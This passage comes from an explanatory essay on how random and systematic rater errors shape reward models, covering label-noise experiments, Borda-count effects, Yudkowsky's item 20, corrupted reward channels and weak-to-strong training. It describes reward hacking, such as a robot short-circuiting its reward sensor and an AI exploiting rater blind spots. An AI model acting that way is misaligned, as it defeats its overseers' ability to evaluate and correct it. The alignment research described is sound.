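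Networks tolerated less noise on harder tasks. When trained with ten random labels for every correct one, a network classified 85% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with five random labels for every correct one, the right class was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time. Larger networks generally lost less accuracy to noise. A perceptron, the simplest network in the study, classified only 40% of MNIST images correctly with 100 random labels for every correct one.

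Each training step averages the weight adjustments from a batch of examples. Random labels push the weights in directions that roughly cancel out, while correct labels keep pushing the same way. Rolnick and colleagues found that bigger batches therefore made networks more robust to random labels. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by writing the exact noise probabilities into the loss, and accuracy then did not fall as the noise increased.

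In practice, averaging out random error takes extra training data. On MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. For the same amount of data, clean labels always did better than noisy ones.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested biased noise on MNIST. They used 20 noisy labels for every correct one and made particular wrong digits more likely than others, in some runs the digits that a network most easily confuses with the right one. Accuracy stayed near its level under evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. When the two were equally common, accuracy fell to about 50%, roughly what choosing between them at random would give. No run made a wrong label more common than the right one.

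These are old experiments on image classifiers. The chance of a wrong label depended only on the image's class, so none of the runs included anything like a preference for long answers.

### When 5.5% of the labels are wrong

A dataset's overall error rate is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it. Suppose developers collect 10,000 comparisons, of which 1,000 are about drug interactions. In each of these, one answer correctly warns the reader and the other wrongly reassures them. Raters choose the reassuring answer 55% of the time, whichever drugs are involved, and make no mistakes on the other 9,000 pairs.

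The dataset then contains 550 wrong labels, or 5.5% of the total. A model that has learned to recognise drug questions, and picks the answer raters usually prefer, will choose the reassuring answer for all 1,000 drug pairs. Its error rate is therefore 10%, nearly twice that of the labels it learned from. If the same 550 mistakes had fallen at random across the dataset, a model with enough data would have made almost no errors. It would also have made almost none if raters had chosen the reassuring answer on 45% of the drug pairs instead of 55%.

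The bias is hardly visible in the reward model's scores, since it would score the reassuring answer only $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$ higher. But anyone who picks the higher-scoring of the two answers would get the reassuring one every time.

Testing on new judgements from the same raters would lead a developer to pick the biased model over a perfect one. The biased model would agree with those judgements on 95.5% of pairs (all 9,000 ordinary ones and 550 of the drug ones), and the perfect model on only 94.5%. Rolnick and colleagues note that even a network robust to noise needs a test set that experts have checked.

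This result depends on the model recognising drug questions as a group. A cruder model that could tell good answers from bad ones, but not drug questions from other questions, would treat the errors as a 5.5% error rate across all questions and get the drug pairs right. A more capable model can therefore be less accurate, at least in theory, if it uses the extra ability to recognise which questions the judges get wrong.

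### Half a point for length

In the drug example the raters' mistakes outnumbered their correct choices. A bias can also do harm by adding a small, constant push to every judgement. Suppose raters judge quality well, apart from random slips, but treat the longer of two answers as slightly better than it is. If $\Delta$ is the longer answer's real advantage, which is negative when it is worse, they choose it with probability

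$$P(\text{longer}) = \sigma(\Delta + 0.5)$$

The 0.5 is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one choice's probability to the other's. The Bradley–Terry model measures rewards in the same units.

When two answers are equally good, raters choose the longer one 62% of the time. A reward model that ignored length would give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and its average loss on such pairs would be 0.693. If it added 0.5 to the longer answer's score, its average loss would be 0.663. Training reduces the loss, so the model learns to add the 0.5.

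More data makes the reward model's estimate of the 0.5 bias more precise. With 100 equal-quality pairs, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.2, so the reward model might miss the bias or double it. The standard error falls to about 0.02 with 10,000 pairs and about 0.002 with a million, so the reward model reproduces the raters' mistake far more precisely.

A length bias of this size reverses a ranking only when the two answers are close in quality, as answers from the same policy often are. If the shorter answer is better by a full point, raters still choose it 62% of the time and the reward model ranks it first. If it is better by 0.3 points, they choose it only 45% of the time and the reward model ranks the longer answer first.

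Random carelessness, by contrast, shrinks every lead but keeps the better answer in each pair ahead. Suppose raters have no length bias but click at random on a fifth of all pairs. An answer that leads by 2 points would then win 80% of the time instead of 88%, and a reward model would estimate its lead at about 1.4 points instead of 2.

### Raters who differ without being wrong

Raters who disagree honestly can also leave a pattern that more data does not remove. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the rater's mood, and which of two sets of instructions the rater was following.

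They proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is the voting rule behind the incentive to misreport described earlier. In their version, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all the answers and a comparison of an answer with itself counts as one half.

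The ranking can differ from the one that would satisfy raters most on average. The table adapts a numerical example from the proofs to ten raters and three answers, and shows how much each rater values each answer.

| Answer | Raters 1–6 | Raters 7–9 | Rater 10 | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

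Answer A has more than twice the average value of B, and six of the ten raters prefer it to B, but the reward model puts B first. This is because B beats C in nine votes out of ten, while A beats C in only six, and the Borda count gives a win over a weak answer as much weight as a win over a strong one. If the developers had left out C, A would have come first, so the winner can depend on which other answers are in the dataset.

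Nobody in this example made a mistake, but the votes don't record that six people care a great deal about A and the rest only slightly prefer something else. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can recover this information from comparisons alone. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone, and answer B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half. The votes split evenly, as they would if B were worth 1 to one half and −3 to the other. B is better than A on average in the first case and worse in the second, but the votes are the same.

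They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A reward model trained on everyone's votes would teach the chatbot to leave the grants out. This would save most users a little reading time, but poorer students might never learn how they could afford to go.

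Hidden context can also be harmless. The reward model still ranks answers by their average value if the part of each answer's value that varies with the context is independent across answers and has the same distribution for each. This condition is the counterpart of symmetric label noise. It fails in the table because raters disagree sharply about A and not at all about C.

An experiment with the Anthropic-HH dataset also shows that the effect of mixed judgements depends on what the model can recognise. Raters judged some pairs of answers by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues expected this mixture to confuse a reward model, but the model could infer from the user's request which standard applied, because most requests in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide this clue, they had to have GPT-3.5 relabel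 a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. The reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the one trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the one trained on the mixture.

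Their remedy, distributional preference learning, trains the reward model to output a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that the judgements depend on something missing from the data. When they ranked answers by the low end of the range, the best version preferred the harmful reply in only 13.4% of pairs, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by just two points. The method works because the two standards conflict. If every judge had made the same mistake, the range would have been narrow and the method would not have detected the mistake.

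### Does robustness to noise answer Yudkowsky?

The difference between random and systematic error is central to a dispute about whether people can make powerful AI safe by rating its behaviour. In *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors" (item 20). On his account, the best predictor of their ratings will therefore predict the errors too, including high ratings for whatever fools the raters. He concludes that a system which perfectly learned and maximised those ratings would kill the people who gave them.

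Critics have replied that biased ratings should make an AI slightly worse rather than deadly. They cite Rolnick and colleagues, who reported that a network can learn to read digits from data with 20 bad labels for every good one, even when the bad labels are skewed towards particular digits.

The answer seems to be that the right label was never less common than any wrong one in those experiments. The proof by Priebe and colleagues depends on the same condition. Accuracy collapsed when a wrong label became as common as the right one, as one would expect if the network learns whichever label is most common. Item 20, by contrast, is about cases where the most common verdict is wrong.

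In this experiment, a network can learn a regular error, such as the label "7" on some of the 1s, without losing accuracy, because the test counts only its top answer. A network that sees the label "7" on 20% of its 1s should learn to give "7" a probability of about 20%, but its top answer is still "1". Accuracy therefore barely moved until the end as the error became more common, which critics could mistake for evidence that the network hadn't learned the error. If the researchers had drawn answers at random according to the network's probabilities, accuracy would have fallen from the start.

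A better objection is that evenly spread noise reduced accuracy, even on ImageNet, where the network had five guesses. If only the most common label mattered, the noise should have had no effect. The networks were probably trained on too little data, in batches too small, for the noise to cancel fully. Accuracy recovered when Rolnick and colleagues added more data at the same ratio of noise, and the decline disappeared in their simulation of infinite batches.

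So the experiments weakly support the statistical part of item 20 and give no evidence against it. The support is weak because nobody tested the most important case, in which the wrong label is in the majority. Experiments that train a strong model on a weaker model's labels are more directly relevant, but the two sides disagree about those too.

The critics are right that predictable errors don't change a model's top answer unless they outnumber correct judgements on some recognisable kind of case. That does happen with some judges. On the items that all nine of Kohli's AI judges got wrong, a model trained on their votes would have no correct label to learn from. Reward models are also more fragile than digit classifiers, because a small bonus for length can reverse close calls even if raters choose the better answer most of the time.

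In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would cause a catastrophe rather than the loss of some value in some places. Wentworth answers that being slightly off everywhere would be fine, but that in some situations human ratings are extremely far from what people want, and a powerful system optimising for ratings would seek those situations out. For example, if raters judge the world from a few snapshots, the system could perfect whatever the cameras see and neglect or destroy the rest.

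Wentworth also points out that item 20 describes what happens if an AI optimises hard for human ratings, but does not show that training on ratings produces such an AI. Wentworth expects that it does, because whenever ratings and people's real wishes differ during training, the AI earns more reward by following the ratings. Tyre is less sure, and suggests that simple aims such as not hurting people might become established early in training, before the AI understands how its raters work. Noise experiments on image classifiers can't settle this disagreement, because a classifier only predicts labels and can't influence the people who provide them.

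## Can a shared bias be detected from the judgements alone?

A shared bias can't be detected from the judgements alone. If every judge leans the same way, the judgements look the same as they would if the judges were accurate and the truth leaned that way. Collecting more judgements or training a more capable model doesn't help tell these two cases apart. To detect a shared bias, developers need something besides the judgements, such as a justified assumption about how the judges err or a few labels they know to be right.

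### Moving the error into the truth

Suppose judge $j$ gives item $x$ the score

$$g_j(x) = f(x) + e_j(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the score the item deserves and $e_j(x)$ is the judge's error. Now choose any pattern $h(x)$, such as two extra points for every long essay. Add it to the truth and subtract it from every judge's error:

$$g_j(x) = \big(f(x) + h(x)\big) + \big(e_j(x) - h(x)\big)$$

Every score stays the same, so nobody who sees only the scores can tell whether the truth is $f$ or $f+h$.

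For example, suppose two raters mark essays out of ten. Both give a short essay 6. Rater 1 gives a long essay 8, and rater 2 gives it 9. The table shows three of the explanations that fit these marks.

| What the long essay deserves | Rater 1's error | Rater 2's error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +2 | +3 |
| 8 | 0 | +1 |
| 10 | −2 | −1 |

Both raters overscore long essays in the top row and underscore them in the bottom row. Rater 2's error is one point higher than rater 1's in every row, and the scores show only this gap, not the errors themselves. Subtracting one rater's score from the other's gives $e_1 - e_2$, which contains neither the truth nor any error the raters share. With more judges, the scores show how far each judge's error is from the average error, but not the average itself. Another 10,000 essays would make the estimates of the gaps more precise but leave the average just as uncertain.

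Votes have the same problem. A reward model may learn that raters give longer answers a half-point bonus, but the votes don't show whether the raters overvalue length or longer answers really are slightly better. Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the effect of length on AI judges, but they still had to compare those judges with people before they could call the effect a bias.

A model trained on a lot of text about writing might detect signs that the raters reward padding. It would then be using information from outside the judgements, and that information also came from people, who may share the raters' tastes.

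### Identical data, opposite decisions

Missing information matters only if it could change what a developer does. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, constructed a small example in which it does. Their version is abstract, but it can be told with essays. Each essay is formal or informal, long or short, and ironic or plain. Call these features $u$, $z$ and $v$, and give each the value +1 (formal, long, ironic) or −1, independently and with equal probability. Two raters give the scores

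$$g_1 = 2u + z + v \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v$$

Rater 1 likes formality and irony, rater 2 dislikes them, and both raters like length. An essay's real quality is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ in world A, where formality and irony make it better, and $-(\tfrac{1}{2}u + v)$ in world B, where they make it worse. The raters give the same scores in both worlds.

A developer must decide whether to use rater 1's scores directly or to train a model, the student, on them and use the student's scores instead. The student can recognise formality and length but not irony, so it learns only how the first two affect a rater's score. The table gives the average squared error of each option.

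| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's own scores | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| A student trained on them | 4.25 | 8.25 |

Training the student makes things worse in world A and better in world B. The scores are the same in both worlds, so any rule that uses only the scores, without randomness, to decide whether to train will give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. Tossing a coin is wrong half the time in each world, and Li and Cai prove that no rule has a better worst case.

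The developer could also train one student on a mixture of the two raters' scores. The best mixture gives rater 1 a weight of 5/8 in world A and 3/8 in world B. Equal weights are the safest choice, with 0.25 extra squared error in either world.

The raters in the example also share a bias. Both reward length, which has no value in either world. In an equal mixture, their opinions on formality and irony cancel, so the average score measures only length. The average has a squared error of 2.25, compared with 3.25 for the more accurate rater. A developer could therefore reasonably prefer the average to either rater and end up training the student on length alone.

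Anyone who knew whether formality was desirable could tell the two worlds apart. Real developers often know things like this, so they may still be able to detect a shared bias. But the example shows that they rely on that knowledge to do so, and that no analysis of the scores can replace it.

### The robot in the shower

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an older result of the same form for agents that learn from rewards. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot could suspect the sensor and bake cakes instead, but it can't tell whether the shower reading or the cake reading is the false one.

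Their proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. Let $R(s)$ be the true reward in situation $s$, between 0 and 1, and let $C_s$ be the function that turns it into the reward the robot observes. The mirror world has the true reward $1 - R(s)$ and the corruption function $C_s^-(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The robot then observes

$$C_s^-\big(1 - R(s)\big) = C_s\big(R(s)\big)$$

which is what it observes in the original world. It therefore behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards over $t$ steps add up to exactly $t$ across the two worlds. Whatever it gains in one, it loses in the other.

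If the observed reward can be corrupted in any way, no agent can guarantee that it will do well. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows the true reward would. Everitt and colleagues prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret that any agent could have. They don't find this surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one.

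They therefore tried an easier problem, in which only a few situations could be corrupt, the agent could never get trapped and high true rewards were common. They considered one agent that maximises the observed reward and another that treats it only as evidence about the true reward. Both can still do almost as badly as possible. With ten situations that might be corrupt, each agent can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 point of reward at every step. The second agent fails because it cannot learn which situations are corrupt, so it settles on the one whose observed reward looks most promising, and that reward may be false.

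Everitt and colleagues prove only that such worst-case environments exist. But their result supports Wentworth's argument that an agent searching for high scores may end up in the few cases where the scores are wrong.

### A preference or a mistake?

Raters' choices depend on both what they want and how well they judge. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could separate the two by observing a person's behaviour. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate. Most people would call this a mistake, but a machine given only the offers could equally infer that people with certain numbers really do value chocolate more.

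In their notation, a person has a reward function $R$, which records what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour. The observed behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. So even if the machine could predict every choice the person would make, it could not rule out any reward function.

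A natural reply is that the machine should prefer the simplest explanation. Suppose a rater usually chooses the longer of two answers. At least four explanations fit:

- The rater wants good answers but overvalues length, by some amount that varies with the circumstances.
- The rater wants exactly the answers they chose, and chooses perfectly.
- The rater wants the opposite of what they chose, and always chooses the worst option by their own standards.
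- The rater wants nothing, and makes these choices mechanically.

Most people would accept only the top explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is the most complicated. It must specify how strong the bias is in each situation, while a short program can construct the other three directly from the choices. They also show that reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the explanation. Therefore, we can't tell whether a rater wants something or its exact opposite by preferring simpler explanations.

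Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, which depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Their claim that sensible explanations are complicated is also a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. The sign reversal doesn't depend on that conjecture, but it does need a reasonable programming language.

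People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A machine would need some of these assumptions too. It can't rely on asking people which of their choices were mistakes, because their answers vary with culture and the order of the questions. A language model presumably learns many of these assumptions from human writing, but this would help least with biases that people don't recognise in themselves.

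### Three judges with independent errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, presented a method for medical records that estimates raters' error rates without knowing the right answers. They applied it to five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The method starts with a guess about each patient's fitness, which can come from the majority opinion. It estimates each rater's error rates as if the guesses were right, uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

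This is consistent with the argument so far because the method also assumes that the raters' answers are independent once the truth is fixed, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. If a patient is unfit for surgery and one anaesthetist misses it, the method assumes the others are no more likely to miss it. This rules out a shared bias from the start. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody understood in 1979 under what conditions such data determine a single answer, and researchers proved them for the general model only later.

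With three raters and yes-or-no questions, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use it to combine unreliable sources of training labels. Write each vote $v_i$ and the truth $Y$ as +1 or −1, and assume that each rater is equally accurate whether the truth is yes or no. Let $a_i$ be rater $i$'s accuracy on a scale from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (guessing) to +1 (always right). If the errors are independent, then on average

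$$\mathbb{E}[v_i v_j] = \mathbb{E}[v_i Y]\,\mathbb{E}[v_j Y] = a_i a_j$$

The left side is the share of items on which two raters agree minus the share on which they disagree, so computing it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8$$

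This corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3.

A square root can also be negative. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so we have to assume that the raters are usually right. A bias that affects most judges puts that assumption in doubt. In the earlier drug example, raters chose the wrong answer 55% of the time. If they erred independently, two of them would agree on 50.5% of drug questions, the same rate as if each had been right 55% of the time.

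The calculation can also go wrong when raters are right more often than not. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and three raters ignore quality and pick the longer one, except for independent slips on 10%, 20% and 30% of pairs. They agree with one another on 74%, 66% and 62% of pairs, as before, so the formula again gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Those figures are how often each rater picks the longer answer. Their real accuracies are 66%, 62% and 58%.

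Medical data show how hard this is to notice. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, examined three radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. The condition of interest was thickening of the lining around the lungs. Each reader could have different rates of false alarms and missed cases, so there were six unknown error rates, plus the unknown share of men with the condition. Three yes-or-no readings have eight possible combinations, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers, just enough to solve for all seven unknowns. With two readers, there would be five unknowns and only three independent numbers.

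The three readers appeared to miss 24%, 36% and 25% of real cases. When Walter and Irwig treated the majority opinion as the truth, the figures fell to about 15%, 25% and 16%, which made all three look more accurate. Reader 2 looks the least accurate either way, but Walter and Irwig point out that the results would also make sense if readers 1 and 3 shared some errors. Judges with the same training may misread the same patients, which makes them look more accurate than they are and can make a more independent colleague look incompetent.

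A fourth judge makes it possible to test whether the judges' errors are independent, because the votes then provide 15 numbers to estimate only nine unknowns. Walter and Irwig warn that the test may miss real correlations, and that a failure can have other causes. The test can also pass when all the judges completely share a bias. If four judges always picked the longer answer, apart from independent slips, their votes would fit the model perfectly, but the model would treat the longer answer as the correct one.

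Two judges can be enough to estimate error rates if the items fall into two groups. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, adapt an older medical design in which researchers give the same two tests to two populations with different rates of disease. Each group supplies three numbers, which makes six in total for six unknowns: the judges' four error rates and the share of real positives in each group. The method works only if the share of positives differs between the groups and each judge's error rates are the same in both. A judge who wrongly approves long replies would have different error rates in the two groups if one group had longer replies.

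So independence lets us detect each judge's personal bias, but only if we assume that the judges share no bias. Panels of AI judges are poorly suited to this assumption, since the errors of the panels described earlier were often strongly correlated.

### Asking about the shower from the kitchen

Everitt and colleagues instead recover the true reward by giving the agent more than one view of each situation. The robot learns about the shower only while standing in it, with a broken sensor. If it could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful, the fault in the shower would not affect the answer. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback.

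The paper's smallest example has two places, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them can be faulty. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first place and 1 in the second. Both observations may be right, or one may be wrong, so three possibilities remain. An agent with decoupled feedback receives reports about both places from each place. If both sets of reports give 0 for the first place and 1 for the second, they must be right, because they could only be wrong if both places were faulty.

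More generally, if at most $q$ places give false reports, the agent can learn the true reward of a situation from the reports of more than $2q$ places, since the correct reports must outnumber the false ones. A single place known to be safe is also enough. For example, the robot's makers might evaluate it carefully in the laboratory.

The assumption suits faulty sensors better than biased people, because a short circuit in the shower affects only the reports made there, while raters who overvalue length do so wherever they work. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions. They also note that, without a limit on the number of faulty places, the agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every report is false in a consistent way. The equivalent rule for a panel of judges would be that more than $2q$ judges are enough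 if at most $q$ are biased, which doesn't help if the bias affects most of them.

### What a few trusted labels cost

The most direct remedy is to obtain some labels known to be correct, and Li and Cai worked out how many a developer needs. In their analysis each trusted label equals the true value plus random noise that averages zero. The developer uses these labels to decide how much weight to give each of $m$ judges when training a student. With $n$ trusted labels, the student's expected squared error exceeds that of the best possible mixture by at most

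$$\frac{v^2 (m-1)}{n}$$

where $v^2$ is an upper limit on the average square of a trusted label's value. For five judges and 400 labels this is $0.01v^2$, and doubling the number of labels halves it. The cost depends on the number of judges and not on the size of the student. Under further conditions, Li and Cai prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

A developer who knows something about the judges can learn more from the same labels. If there are at least three judges and a version of the independence assumption holds, the developer needs to learn only one unknown number to find the best mixture. The loss then falls to $v^2/n$, however many judges there are.

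Li and Cai also simulated the other decision from the essay example, whether to train a student on a set of scores or use the scores directly. When all the decisions depended on the same missing fact, about 100–110 trusted labels were enough to get every one right about 90% of the time, whether there were two decisions or 256. When the decisions were unrelated, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for two decisions to 749 for 256. The number therefore depends on how many separate facts are missing, and it grows slowly as more are missing.

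But these labels only help the developer choose between judges, which can't remove a bias that all the judges share. In the essay example, both raters give length the same bonus, so every weighted average of their scores contains the whole bonus, and even the best mixture trains a student that rewards length. To remove the bonus, the developer would have to use the trusted labels to correct the student itself, which Li and Cai's results do not cover.

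A small set of trusted labels can reveal a bias that comes up often. In the drug example, a random sample of 50 trusted labels would include about five drug questions, and the trained model would get all of them wrong.

Bias that affects only rare cases is much harder to detect. If a bias affects one comparison in 1,000, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of missing it. Li and Cai's bounds include this chance and show that rare cases can dominate the total error if mistakes on them are large enough. A developer who already suspects a particular bias can look for those cases, but that again requires knowledge from outside the judgements.

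The exact figures apply to squared error and to students whose output depends linearly on their training labels. Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data, so they are at best a rough guide for language models. The assumption that the noise averages zero matters more, because if the trusted labellers also like long essays, their labels also contain $h$ and the check will make the bias look correct.

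### Can an honest minority be found?

*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) proves that an agent can recover the true reward even when most of its evaluators are biased. In the paper's experiments, the agent often succeeded when 80% of its evaluators were biased. This appears to contradict the earlier results.

Their agent starts by trusting all its evaluators equally and learns from the weighted average of their scores. Occasionally it also consults an *axiom*, an internal check that doesn't depend on the evaluators. It then reduces each evaluator's weight according to how far that evaluator's score $y_m$ was from the check's value $z$:

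$$w_m \leftarrow w_m \, e^{-\eta |y_m - z|}$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how quickly trust falls. If, on average, biased evaluators disagree with the check by at least $\gamma$ more than honest ones do, their share of the total weight shrinks exponentially with the number of checks.

One experiment used a grid of squares with a goal worth 20 points, lava worth −50 and a "candy" square worth 0. The 80% of evaluators who were biased scored the candy at +10 and the lava at −1. The axiom specified only the lava's true value, −50. If $\eta = 0.5$ and honest evaluators report −50 for the lava, a single check on the lava would multiply each biased evaluator's weight, relative to an honest one's, by $e^{-24.5}$, or about two parts in 100 billion. The agent would then give almost no weight to the biased evaluators' candy scores either.

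This depends on two assumptions. One is that the check is trustworthy. The theorem about evaluators who adapt to avoid detection requires $z$ to be an unbiased estimate of the true reward, so $z$ is in effect a trusted label. In another experiment, most evaluators penalised a simulated hopping robot for moving. Ghasemi and Crowley describe the check there as a test of forward progress, but in their list of settings it is the true reward itself. If the list is right, the agent needed the true reward to find out which evaluators agreed with it.

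The check must also expose the biased evaluators, a condition that Ghasemi and Crowley call *informational dominance*. The grid satisfies it because the evaluators who overpraise the candy also play down the lava. If they had been honest about the lava and wrong only about the candy, they would have passed every check and kept 80% of the weight, and the agent would have gone for the candy.

Small biases can survive even a good check. If the check's typical error is $\sigma$, the theorem guarantees only that evaluators with a bias above $2\sigma$ lose influence. A half-point bonus for length could therefore survive if the check is typically wrong by a quarter of a point or more.

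In the experiments, each method stopped working where the theory predicted. In a simpler test with ten possible actions, the method of Dawid and Skene did well when 20% of evaluators were biased and failed at 60%, as expected, since it assumes evaluators are usually right. The agent with the check worked at both levels. It failed when every evaluator was biased, because no honest evaluator was left to rely on.

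The method should therefore work best against raters who are unreliable in general. Raters who click without reading will fail arithmetic checks, so a developer can reasonably distrust their opinions about style too. But careful raters who overvalue length will pass the same checks and keep their full influence.

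## Does a stronger model correct its teacher's errors or copy them?

A stronger model usually corrects some of its teacher's errors and copies others. It tends to ignore mistakes that it can't predict and to copy mistakes that follow a simple rule, even when the two kinds are equally common. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a small AI model takes the place of the fallible human judge and a larger model learns from its labels. The larger model often outperforms the smaller one, but this is only weak evidence that it would correct a bias shared by human judges.

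### How weak-to-strong training works

People may one day have to train models whose work they can't reliably judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) simulated this situation with a small model as the teacher and a much larger one as the student. They trained the teacher on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained the student on the teacher's labels alone. To find out what the student could have achieved, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels and called its accuracy the ceiling.

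Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports a side experiment in which AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled photographs to train a newer model. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, its student 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between its teacher and the version trained on correct labels, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.42. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if every label had been right.

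Training rewards a student for reproducing its teacher's labels, mistakes included, so it isn't obvious that the student should beat its teacher. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data it should reproduce the labels perfectly, for a PGR of zero. But they hoped that a large model would already have learned most of the task from its earlier training on text, so that the labels would only have to indicate which task to do. For example, mostly correct labels on film reviews might be enough to show that the task is to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and the student could then use its own better reading ability to classify them.

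### What the students recovered in 2023

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used roughly ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense, large students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the teacher was only a little weaker, but almost none of it with the smallest teachers.

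The third task was reward modelling, based on people's choices between ChatGPT answers. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

The "correct" labels in the reward-modelling task were the human raters' own choices. The PGR therefore measures how well a student matched those choices after training on a small model's poor predictions of them. If the raters all overvalued length, a student that learned to overvalue length would have scored higher. So the experiment can show whether a student corrects the small model's mistakes, but not whether it corrects a bias that the raters share.

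Burns and colleagues also found direct signs of copying. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is possible only if they shared some mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping each student when its accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but a developer needs correct labels to find that peak.

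Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models have trouble fitting smaller models' errors from limited data. They also added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes.

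### The same number of errors, but different kinds

In an appendix to the same paper, Burns and colleagues held the teacher's error rate fixed and changed which labels were wrong. These models are now old, but the results are some of the most useful evidence on biased labels.

Burns and colleagues began with simple classifiers that answered science questions using features taken from inside a language model. Each teacher could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any teacher exactly. The student did little better than its teachers and copied many of their mistakes. The researchers then replaced the teachers' labels with correct ones and flipped some at random to match the original error rate. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

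A third version of the experiment added random errors to the labels of a teacher with 300 features. The student was roughly as accurate as the teacher had been before the noise was added, because it removed the random errors but kept the teacher's own.

They then made several sets of faulty labels for their language tasks, again with the same error rate in each. The wrong labels fell on random questions in one set, on the longest questions in another, and on the questions the ceiling model found hardest in another. The students' accuracy varied widely between the sets. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but with a real teacher's errors they often improved for a while and then began to learn the errors. They learned the errors much faster when these fell on the longest questions.

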